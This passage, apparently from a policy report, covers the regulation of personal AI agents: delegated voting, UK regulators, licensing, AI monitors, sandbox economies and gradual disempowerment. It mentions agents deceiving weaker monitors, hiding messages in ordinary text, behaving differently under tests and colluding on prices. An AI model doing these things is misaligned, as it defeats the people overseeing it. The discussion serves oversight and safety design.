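Such a small number of agents can matter because the independent voters produce only a small lead for the right answer, on average about 551 votes to 450. A block of 100 votes for the wrong answer can erase that lead. A better model doesn't solve the problem. If everyone uses a model that is right 80% of the time, each vote is more likely to be right, but the majority's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 80%.

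Real agents lie somewhere between these extremes, because each also knows something about its own user. The similarity of opinions in Habermolt is a reason for concern, and Event Horizon's agents often voted together. Event Horizon reported that 178 of 191 voters supported a lower quorum and 79 of 96 supported a grant programme. Their users might have voted the same way, but nobody checked. People's errors aren't independent either, since people read the same newspapers and follow the same parties.

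Many political questions have no right answer. On these questions, errors that agents share push the result towards the model's biases. *Generative AI voting* (2024) argues that fair voting rules make collective choices resilient to such biases. That is plausible for a city budget that funds many projects, where a bias may change only a few of them, but a yes-or-no referendum lacks this protection because it decides a single question.

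A DAO could cap the share of votes cast by agents that use the same model. In the example, a 5% cap would keep the majority right 97% of the time. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no DAO currently caps agents' voting power. A cap would require providers to disclose which model they use, and models from different companies can still share errors.

### Is a vote more than a preference?

Event Horizon treats a vote as information about what somebody wants. Critics reply that voting is also an act by which a citizen takes some responsibility for the result. The law does allow some delegation. Britain, for example, lets a voter who will be away appoint another person as her proxy, but the proxy acts in a particular election on her instructions and commits an offence if he misuses the vote.

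A more practical objection is that voting agents could weaken the secret ballot. When nobody can prove how someone voted, it is risky to buy votes and hard to punish people for their votes. An agent that votes leaves records with its provider, and an employer or a violent husband could demand to see them. This makes public elections a bad place to start. Company votes are more suitable because shareholders already appoint proxies and fund managers already vote on behalf of millions of investors. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes using AI in shareholder votes.

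People also form their views by taking part in deliberation. Participants in the Habermas Machine study often changed their minds and moved closer together, but when agents deliberate, their users are absent. Event Horizon's report on the quorum proposal included a debate between two agents, "Alice" and "Bob", and estimated that the debate had raised supporters' conviction from 85 to 90 out of 100, although no supporter had spoken in it. Low and colleagues consider it an open question whether delegated deliberation can change the people it represents. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, which agents can't build for their users.

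Most citizens never attend an assembly, so many users of an agent would lose nothing, but an agent may persuade some who would have attended that they needn't. One remedy is for the agent to interview its user about each topic and abstain if she doesn't answer. She would then have to think about the question for a few minutes, and on Habermolt such interviews were also associated with more varied opinions. This requirement would greatly reduce the number of votes cast, which providers would dislike.

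Steering by providers is the most dangerous problem because of its scale. Suppose 10 million voters delegate to one provider, and an update moves 1% of their ballots from one party to the other. Those 100,000 votes change the margin by 200,000. No individual voter could tell, since agents also make unintended mistakes. If agents get a quarter of votes wrong, an auditor who compared their votes with the real choices of 1,000 volunteers would have a random error of about 1.6 percentage points, enough to hide the shift. The auditor would need roughly 10,000 volunteers to have a reasonable chance of noticing it.

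Newspapers and parties also steer voters, but they do it in public, where opponents can answer. Gudiño and colleagues point out that people can switch between competing models, which reduces the risk of manipulation, but switching helps only if somebody detects the steering.

### Compared with low turnout and human representatives

Delegation to agents compares better with existing democracies than with an ideal one. Beccuti and Schneider (2026) explain in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* that turnout is often low because studying a proposal takes effort and one vote rarely changes the outcome, so even people who care have little reason to vote or become informed. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an analysis of over 370 proposals in two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, in which as few as three to five voters could decide most votes. Five independent voters who are each right 55% of the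 time produce a correct majority only 59% of the time, so they would do almost as well if they all relied on one equally accurate model.

Low turnout also distorts results when one side votes at a higher rate than the other. Suppose 5,500 of a town's 10,000 residents support a bus lane and 4,500 oppose it, but only 20% of supporters vote, compared with 40% of opponents. The bus lane would lose by 1,800 votes to 1,100, even though most residents support it. Agents could vote for everyone who doesn't vote themselves.

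| Who votes | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 5,500 | 4,500 |
| Only those who turn out | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| Agents for the rest, right for 75% of each side | 5,075 | 4,925 |
| Agents for the rest, right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents | 4,720 | 5,280 |

Even fairly inaccurate agents restore the majority's choice if they are equally inaccurate for both sides. If they are more accurate for one side, the minority side can win with 100% turnout, which makes the result look more legitimate than it is. The Brazilian models had such gaps in accuracy. An authority should test agents' accuracy for each group before it counts any of their votes.

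Human representatives fail in other ways. They vote on many issues that their voters never considered, and the Brazilian test suggests that a candidate's programme predicts people's preferences less accurately than a model does. In some DAOs, members delegate their votes to people who study the proposals, but these delegates need a reason to do the work. Beccuti and Schneider proved that if one answer looks more likely from the start, no payment rule can always make honest voting a delegate's single best choice. Their model assumes that delegates care only about money and effort, but many people have other motives too.

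An agent can read every proposal for pennies, which spares its user the effort. But according to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), it may miss changes outside the organisation, its user may trust it too much to notice, and outsiders may learn to manipulate it. A human representative can also negotiate compromises, answer questions in public and be voted out.

For the bus lane, the town could poll 1,001 randomly chosen residents, which would be cheaper than either option. If all of them answered, a majority of them would support the lane 99.9% of the time, by the same calculation as for the flood defences. Getting them all to answer would be hard, but an agent would help by explaining the proposal to its user and reminding her to reply, while leaving the decision to her.

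## Supervising agents and testing rules before adopting them

Many of the rules proposed so far work only if somebody checks that companies follow them. To enforce a ban on secret commissions, for instance, an inspector has to see a provider's accounts. A good supervisor would see what agents do, act before damage spreads and not depend on the companies it oversees, but no candidate meets all three requirements.

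| Supervisor | What it can see | How fast it can act | How companies could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Records of firms it regulates, complaints | Days for those firms, weeks or months for others | It relies on the industry for expertise |
| Licensing body | Plans and test results before launch | Months to grant a licence, days to suspend one | Licence holders want rules that keep newcomers out |
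| Licensed private regulator | Its clients' systems | Hours to weeks | Clients choose it and pay it |
| Platform | Everything agents do on its own service | Milliseconds | It may already compete with the agents |
| Standards body | Technical designs, but not conduct | Months or years | Large companies supply most of the engineers |
| Other AI agents | Every action that somebody logs | Seconds | Whoever runs them can tune them, and outsiders can deceive them |

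### Britain's sector regulators

Britain relies mainly on regulators that existed before AI agents did. The four that issued October's joint statement, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO) and Ofcom, coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 16 November 2026 they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about their joint work on personal AI agents and what they expect of firms (DRCF 2026). Loosemore quotes their complaint that firms' engagement had not been "consistently early or open".

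KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) pieces together the rest of the letter from other published accounts. Before launch, firms must check whether they need authorisation and must deal with the risks of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading advice. They must assess later changes to the product by the same standards. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers keep their duties to customers who act through agents.

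The letter adds no new powers, but early contact matters because regulators are slow once a product is in use. The ICO and Ofcom took four weeks to open investigations after X's chatbot Grok produced pictures that undressed real women and children, and Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* (2026) presents that as quick. A million agents each making one purchase a day would make 28 million purchases in that time.

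A week after the letter, the FCA published its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or invest. A company that does these things may need authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider. The household's agent can compare energy tariffs without involving the FCA, but if an update lets it arrange a loan for a new heat pump, its provider may have become a credit broker.

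The FCA can also act faster against firms inside this boundary. It can order an authorised firm to stop an activity immediately, but it usually needs a court order to stop a company it has never authorised.

Like the CMA, the FCA holds firms responsible for AI systems they buy from others, and it holds their senior managers responsible too. Albu adds that firms should prepare for customers who act through agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and whether to accept payments that an agent orders. Banks can decide differently, so an agent may be able to pay from an account at one bank but not at another. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's advice to consumers includes approving each transaction or setting limits in advance.

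The FCA publishes examples of good and poor practice in using AI, and does not plan extra regulations for it. The collection, *AI in financial services* (2026), appeared in October and was last updated on 1 December. It draws on supervision, contact with industry and the FCA's testing schemes. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), one of the collection's messages is that agents need clear limits. Examples can warn other firms much sooner than a formal rule, which may need a year of consultation. But a firm can always argue that its own case is different, and regulators learn most from the firms that cooperate.

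Some harms concern several regulators. Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that uses personal data to commit fraud on a streaming service, which could involve all four members of the regulators' forum. Other harms may concern none of them directly. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a report on AI in retail finance, estimates that British savers have £300 billion in low-interest accounts. Agents would help savers by moving this money, but if they moved a tenth of it in one weekend, £30 billion would leave banks that had lent much of it out. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Bank of England, which supervises banks' solvency, is not a member of the forum, and neither is the energy regulator.

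Ministers as well as companies put pressure on the regulators. In February 2026 ministers asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting AI adoption, according to UKTN's *Ministers call on regulators to enable safe AI adoption* (2026). UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, argued against premature guidance and asked for a say in any intervention. Regulators need the industry's technical knowledge, but the people who supply it gain from lenient rules. The FCA's AI Lab helps firms develop products that the FCA may later have to judge, so different staff should do the two jobs. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) offers some evidence that British regulators can still change what large companies do. It reports that ten developers changed how they handle data after pressure from the ICO.

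### Licensing agents before they start

A registry like the one in Warner's bill records who runs an agent, while a licensing body also decides whether the agent may run. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover small debts and is the first law firm in England and Wales to deliver its services through AI. The system may not propose case law, which language models sometimes invent. The client has to approve each step, and named solicitors are accountable for the results.

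The authority licensed a company for a task, rather than a model. This seems right, because an agent's exam result, like its reputation, goes out of date when an update replaces the model. Exams also reveal less about software used on a large scale. If an agent handles *n* test cases without a serious error, its true error rate is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

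(1 − 3/*n*)^*n* ≈ 5%

If an agent handles 300 test cases perfectly, its error rate is probably below 1%, but an agent that files a million cases a year could still make up to 10,000 serious errors. Reducing that limit to 100 would require 30,000 perfect test cases, so the tests would have to be automated. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) points out that models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. A licence should therefore require checks on real cases after launch.

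Licensing is easiest to justify for infrastructure, where one mistake affects people who never chose the agent. If a provider's agents switch on 100,000 heat pumps of 3 kilowatts at the same moment, demand jumps by 300 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. Britain's Energy Act 2023 allows ministers to require licences for companies that control such loads. A licence could make companies stagger the start times. Britain already requires home car chargers to delay their start by a random period, normally up to ten minutes.

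Licences also protect the companies that have them from new competitors. If a licence costs £500,000, a start-up with 10,000 customers pays £50 per customer, while a company with 5 million pays 10p. Large providers may therefore ask for strict licensing. A cheaper licence with a limit on the number of customers would let newcomers start without exposing many people to an untested agent.

### Private regulators that compete

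Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the goals of AI regulation and license private companies to find ways of achieving them. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such companies would oversee.) For agents that shop, it could work like this:

1. The government sets a target, for example that agents exceed their mandates in at most one purchase in 10,000.
2. It licenses several private regulators that have shown they can achieve it.
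3. Every provider must buy supervision from one of them, but can choose which.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, inspects its clients and penalises breaches.
5. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

Public agencies struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay, and the agencies' rules go out of date. Private regulators can hire the same engineers as AI companies, and they have a reason to invent cheaper tests because these attract clients.

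Lenient supervision attracts clients too, as it does for certifiers such as TRUSTe. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. Suppose a private regulator earns an extra £1 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth £20 million. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence rises by at least 5 percentage points a year:

0.05 × £20m = £1m

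In a regulatory market, the government can judge private regulators by results when harms are frequent enough to count, such as purchases outside an agent's mandate. This doesn't work for rare disasters, because a lax regulator's clients may go ten years without one. The government also can't credibly threaten to withdraw a private regulator's licence if that regulator oversees 60% of all agents, because doing so would leave most of the market unsupervised. Regulatory markets therefore look better suited to shopping agents than to power grids, and would need a limit on each private regulator's share.

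### Platforms, standards bodies and other agents

Platforms can block an agent in the middle of a transaction, but they shouldn't write the rules, because some of them sell rival agents. Standards bodies influence what every other supervisor can see, though they don't monitor anyone themselves. If a payment standard doesn't require a record of the user's original request, regulators can't later compare that request with what the agent bought. Six card networks own EMVCo, whose draft framework covers consumers' consent to agents' payments. Consumer groups and regulators therefore need seats on such bodies before the standards are final.

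AI agents are the only supervisors that could read every log, but they would produce many false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of which break a rule, and a monitoring agent catches 95% of the violations but wrongly flags 1% of the other actions. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones a day, far more than people can review. If a second monitor, equally accurate and with independent errors, must confirm each alarm, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain. If both monitors run on the same model, the second may repeat the first's mistakes and remove very few of the false alarms.

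Pierucci and colleagues warn that capable agents can learn to deceive weaker ones and can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. Monitors should therefore come from a different company than the agents they watch, and should have only as much power as their accuracy justifies. Software can delay a suspicious purchase by an hour on its own, because a false alarm would do little harm, but a person should decide whether to close someone's account.

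### Trying rules in a separate economy

Before adopting a rule, regulators could test it on agents that trade among themselves. *Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where agents deal with one another, and classifies such economies by whether somebody designed them and how much they affect the economy outside.

| Origin | Closed boundary | Open boundary |
|---|---|---|
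| Deliberate | Agents test an energy tariff with play money | A trial with real customers and a spending cap |
| Spontaneous | Agents trade computing time in a currency that no shop accepts | Personal agents buy from ordinary shops |

Tomašev and colleagues think we are drifting towards a spontaneous, open agent economy, in which agents join the human economy. A crash among agents could then spread to everyone else. No single company can prevent this, because how open the economy is depends on what all companies do.

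One partial barrier is a separate currency for agents. If agents could exchange at most £1 million worth of it for pounds each day, a collapse in their economy could drain no more than that per day through the exchange, which would give people time to respond. But a separate currency wouldn't stop an agent from doing harm in other ways, such as cancelling a delivery or revealing a secret. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since its value comes from what it does for people outside it.

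They expect the right boundary to differ by sector, with agents in higher-risk sectors perhaps starting in a closed economy. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a later paper from Google DeepMind, proposes closed and half-open economies, combined with audits, reputation systems and oversight. Regulators would still have to decide when to open the boundary.

It makes sense to give agents real information before letting their actions take effect. They could first receive real prices without having their orders executed. The formula for exams then gives a rough minimum length for the trial. After 3,000 simulated days without a crash, the daily risk is probably below 1 in 1,000, which still allows a crash about every three years. The next stage could use a limited amount of real money. If agents lost 20% of their money on the worst simulated day, and the regulator is willing to risk £5 million, it can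 set the limit at £25 million. Each stage needs new tests, because real money attracts fraudsters who had no reason to attack the simulation.

The FCA already has versions of both stages. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and data for experiments, and its AI Live Testing supports them as they try products in real markets. Which?, a consumer organisation, supports such sandboxes if they are also used to find regulatory blind spots. This requires the regulator to test the rules themselves by running the same products with and without a given rule, whereas a normal sandbox shows whether a product is acceptable under the existing rules. The Agentic Policy Sprint that the FCA plans with firms and policymakers would be a good opportunity to design such trials.

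### What happens in simulated societies

In GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents fish from a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave double before the next month, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock recovers fully every time. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons, then 40, and is gone in the third month.

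The researchers tested 15 models. All but the most capable failed to keep the resource going, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The models are old by now, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current ones. It is also weak evidence about people. Elinor Ostrom documented fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots and rotated daily, so that everybody had a turn at the best ones.

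Pierucci and colleagues want to put such rules into software that surrounds the agents. Their "governance graph" sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions have a cost, and how to record and review the evidence. A shop's pricing agent, for example, might go from good standing to a warning, then to a fine, and return to good standing after a period of pricing independently.

*Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs*, a companion experiment, tested whether governance graphs reduce collusion. In a Cournot market, companies choose how much to sell, and the price falls as the total rises, so they can raise prices by holding back supply. The experiment compared agents without special rules, agents whose instructions prohibited collusion, and agents under a governance graph with penalties, with 90 runs of each. Severe collusion occurred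 in 50% of the runs without rules and 5.6% of those with the graph. The written prohibition brought no reliable improvement.

This is good evidence that enforced penalties can restrain these agents better than instructions do. However, the experiment's enforcer had a full record of a simple market, which no real competition authority has.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) wanted to see which economic relations would develop if agents had much more freedom. Each simulated world had six identical agents with 38 units of energy. An agent used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and dropped out when it ran out of energy. Three cybersecurity tasks a day offered rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could talk, vote and give one another energy, but nobody told them how to organise themselves. The researchers ran 24 worlds for up to 25 days each, using GPT and DeepSeek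 models.

In a separate world without paid work, the agents sent 76 public messages and transferred nothing. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents made 86 transfers. Thirty of these let an agent continue when it couldn't otherwise have paid the next day's charge.

In half of these 12 worlds, an elected agent assigned the work. The rest held the same elections, but the winner had no power and the system assigned work at random. Giving the winner real power raised a 0-to-1 measure of inequality by 0.085, but it also reduced the number of days on which work went unassigned by about 2.7. A difference this large would arise in only 10 of the 400 ways of dividing the worlds between the two groups, so it is probably real, though 12 worlds are too few to estimate its size precisely.

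The researchers then changed one feature at a time in 12 further worlds. Replacing political words with neutral symbols didn't stop agents from competing for the office. When energy no longer affected survival, transfers fell from 41 to 1, but agents still held 89 contested elections. They also promised access to work 36 times and kept 9 of those promises. Zhang and Shang conclude that organisation follows from enforceable rights and consequences rather than names.

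These societies were also very poor. In the main comparison, agents earned 944 units in total but owed 2,373 in daily charges alone, and they lasted 11 days on average. The results may not apply to agents whose users can top up their accounts.

### What this can tell us about people

Simulations are most useful for finding faults in a rule before people depend on it. If agents find a way around a cap on job applications within an hour, people with agents will probably find it too. One successful run is much weaker evidence about a rule than a failed one, because a simulation tests only the situations that arise in it. Gurney's copied agents, for example, completed every task, so the experiment didn't show what happens when agents fail to perform a duty they share.

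Language models can sometimes predict what people will do. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 could predict the effects measured in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect, and it did as well on unpublished studies, but it tended to overestimate the size of the effects. Answering a survey is also much simpler than living under a rule for years as courtesy, resentment and habits change. A model asked about the Israeli nurseries would probably predict that fines increase lateness, but the study may have been in its training data.

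A regulator can check a simulation by using it to predict the result of a small local trial before anyone publishes the data. If the simulation correctly predicts the direction of the effect in several such trials, the regulator can use it to choose which rules to test in larger trials. It shouldn't replace those larger trials, particularly when a rule affects people without agents, because these simulations leave them out.

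### Deciding when to revise a rule

Some faults in a rule will appear only after it is adopted. Regulators should decide beforehand which signs would make them reconsider the rule, since later they will be tempted to explain bad results away.

| Sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders discover more incidents than companies report | Silence is cheaper than reporting | Raise the penalty for concealment |
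| Agents leave the official interface and imitate people | Compliance brings burdens but no better access | Protect identified agents from unjustified blocking |
| Harm is concentrated among one private regulator's clients | Lenient supervision | Inspect the regulator |
| Test purchases get worse but complaints don't rise | Users can't see the harm | Base decisions on tests |
| No new providers enter the market | The licence costs too much | Offer a cheaper licence with a customer limit |

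Each sign needs a threshold that it will rarely cross by chance. If a regulator normally receives 200 independent complaints a month, the number will exceed 230 by chance only about once in five years. A month with more than 230 complaints therefore justifies an investigation, but not yet a new rule. The regulator should adjust for the number of transactions, because complaints will double if twice as many people use agents. It can learn more about a rule's effects by introducing it in some regions a year before others, since a new model released everywhere will affect both groups and so is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

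Legislatures can force a review of a rule by giving it an expiry date. But companies that dislike a safety rule can then end it just by delaying its renewal. For safety rules, a compulsory review is safer than automatic expiry, and someone other than the regulator that wrote the rule should do the review.

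## Keeping people in control as institutions come to rely on agents

A benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers and handles every claim with agents can hardly switch the agents off, even if the rules say that it may. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that dependence of this kind could slowly cost people their influence over companies, culture and governments. No agent has to rebel for this to happen. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

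1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, spending, taxes and consent.
2. AI agents can increasingly replace people in these roles.
3. Competition rewards the companies and states that replace them.
4. Institutions may therefore drift away from what people want, although each agent obeys its principal.

Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction. Someone could accept all four steps and still doubt that it would go that far.

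### Institutions that no longer need people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' everyday need for people may matter more. Wages account for about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending for about 70%, so most companies have to employ people, sell to them or both. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse an order.

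Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, £70 billion of it from people's wages and spending. If a tenth of the population stops working and buying in protest, it loses revenue at a rate of £7 billion a year. If AI companies come to pay £90 billion of the total, the same protest costs the government only £1 billion a year, and it has less reason to give way.

One could object that ownership and votes don't depend on labour, since pensioners live on savings and politicians court them. But pensioners' rights depend on courts and governments that still need the rest of the population. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's (2025) argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power when the economy is growing fast. England's landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Most aristocrats stayed comfortable,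 so the example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they will end up poor.

The closest precedent is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues regard such states as less responsive to their people. Political scientists disagree about how general this is. Ross (2001) found that oil tends to hinder democracy, while Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests institutions built before the new money arrives can survive it, which is a reason to adopt safeguards early.

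### Replacement and competition

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to others, but agents might be able to do the new tasks as well. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argue that not even artificial general intelligence promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, notes that most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do. That is true, but those others are people whose families and neighbours live under the same institutions.

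People might also decline to trade with AI. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a buyer who considers where her money goes after she spends it. Suppose she gets 10 units of benefit from each dollar she spends on her own production and 18 from each dollar she spends on an AI's products. If she and the AI spend everything on each other, each holds half of the money in the long run, so she gets 9 units, half of 18. If she buys only from herself while the AI keeps buying from her, she ends up with all of the money and gets 10. Buying from the AI is therefore worthwhile only if its products give her at least twice as much benefit per dollar as her own. In some of the model's equilibria with more than two parties, weaker agents stop buying from far stronger ones.

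A country might reason this way about its imports, but a shopper doesn't consider how the seller will spend her money. The model also leaves out scarce resources. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-driven businesses could outbid people for land and energy, which would hurt people who trade only with one another.

Competition puts pressure on companies to replace people. Suppose two insurers each handle a million claims a year, and a human review costs $12. If the first reviews every claim and the second reviews 1%, the first spends $12 million a year and the second spends $120,000. Unless customers will pay for the extra care, the first insurer has to copy the second or lose business to it.

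The law can remove this disadvantage by requiring both insurers to review claims. Airlines compete fiercely, but large passenger jets still carry two pilots because regulators everywhere require them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies will try harder to evade a rule the more money it costs them, and that countries with strict rules may fall behind those without. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. This seems too pessimistic for services that people buy at home, such as insurance, since a regulator can hold foreign sellers to the same rule. Their argument is more convincing for armies, because no authority can impose a rule on all of them.

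Researchers disagree about how much time there is to adapt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they call for institutional reform. If they are right, legislatures have more time than they would if capabilities alone set the pace. But part of the delay comes from people who have to understand and approve each change, and an organisation in a hurry has a reason to remove them from the process.

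### When every agent is loyal

If each person had a capable agent that served only her, she might have more influence than before. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and include faithful AI delegates among their remedies. But an agent makes its owner's existing resources go further, so it does much less for someone whose main resource was that others needed her work.

Loyal agents can also do their jobs well and together produce a result that none of their principals wanted. One company's agent finds a way to manage with fewer staff, another's lobbies against a tax on automation, and a minister's finds savings in the civil service. Kulveit and colleagues stress that such changes reinforce one another, because companies can turn economic power into political influence.

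Remedies can move the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, it prevents poverty but gains leverage over people, because they rely on it for their living and it no longer needs their taxes.

### Machines that make more machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a market that drifts to an extreme outcome even though people own every firm and can unplug every machine. In their model, each machine turns electricity into output. Its software devotes the first *h* units of output to building new machines, which run the same software, and the rest to goods for people. Each machine must be replaced after one period, so the efficient value is *h* = 1.

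Now a copying error creates a few machines with *h* = 1.01. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of these machines can fall so low that firms don't give them enough power to multiply. If buyers can't tell machines apart, those with the higher *h* get the same electricity as the rest and spread, and the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

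Ely and Szentes's main result is that imperfect monitoring leads to the same outcome, however precise it is. Suppose buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made, and scrap all of its copies if an efficient machine could not have produced that reading. Then

growth per generation = *h* × chance of a normal reading

Let the reading be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with errors near zero the most likely and the chance falling in a straight line to nothing at 0.1. A machine with *h* = 1.05 gets caught 12.5% of the time, so its line shrinks (1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92). But one with *h* = 1.01 gets caught only 0.5% of the time, and its line grows:

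1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005

As deviations get smaller, the chance of catching them falls faster than the advantage they bring, so some deviation always spreads.

The theorem doesn't establish how fast this happens. At this rate, a line that starts as one machine in a million needs about 2,800 generations to match the efficient machines in number. If the readings were ten times as precise, even the fastest-growing deviation would need about 276,000 generations. Better monitoring can therefore delay this a great deal.

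The result rests on several assumptions:

- Machines install their own software on all the hardware they build.
- Small errors in copying occur.
- The supply of electricity is fixed.
- Firms care only about profit, and nobody but the market polices the machines.
- The noise in the readings fades out smoothly, so that tiny deviations almost never show.

Changing the last one can reverse the outcome. If inspectors also determined exactly what a random 5% of machines had made, and scrapped the copies of any that made too many, the growth rate in the example would fall to about 0.95 and the greedy line would die out.

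Real developers also choose which models to copy, and can check that a digital copy is exact. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich make a related objection to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and compare AI development with domestication, in which breeders select for obedience. But such selection helps only with traits that breeders can observe, which is the difficulty that Ely and Szentes's model describes. The model is best read as a warning about letting AI systems build their successors with only market prices as a check, and has little bearing on shopping agents.

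### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public about how much control people should hand over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, said some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely pass authority to superintelligent systems. It also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

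Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from his writing that he supports a handover.

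All three executives say that people should stay in control, while all three companies sell products that automate more and more work. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, discusses the belief that AI will inevitably take over the running of institutions. This belief may matter more than anyone's preference. In the lecture on which he based the essay, Ball said that the industry largely expects this takeover because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). He wants people to reject that belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that the companies say they do not want to hand control to AI but have no better plan, and that the only sound alternative he knows is not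 to build superintelligence.

Amodei's distinction works for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination while a legislature sets the speed limit. It works less well for tasks that have a larger effect in combination. Suppose one agent at the benefits office decides claims, another hears appeals, a third forecasts costs and a fourth drafts next year's eligibility rules. Each completes a task, but together they govern who gets help. A better test is whether people can still change the goals and reverse the results. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, similarly distinguishes carrying out operations, which a principal can delegate, from setting goals and limits. An agent that can change its own permissions is doing more than carrying out operations, because it can set its own limits.

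### What safeguards cost and how they fail

Each of the main safeguards can survive on paper after it has stopped working.

| Safeguard | Main cost | How it becomes a formality | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved for people | Staff time and delay | Reviewers approve whatever the agent recommends | They miss errors that testers plant |
| Delegation that expires unless renewed | Regular reviews, less certainty for providers | Renewal becomes routine | Nobody ever refuses or changes a renewal |
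| Ability to run without agents | Spare staff, simpler procedures | Managers announce drills and choose easy cases | Urgent cases pile up in a surprise drill |
| Broad ownership of AI capital | Buying the stake | People sell their shares or have no say in the votes | A few holders control most votes |
| Measures of human influence | Collecting and publishing data | Organisations relabel agents' decisions as human | The official figure is steady while test results get worse |

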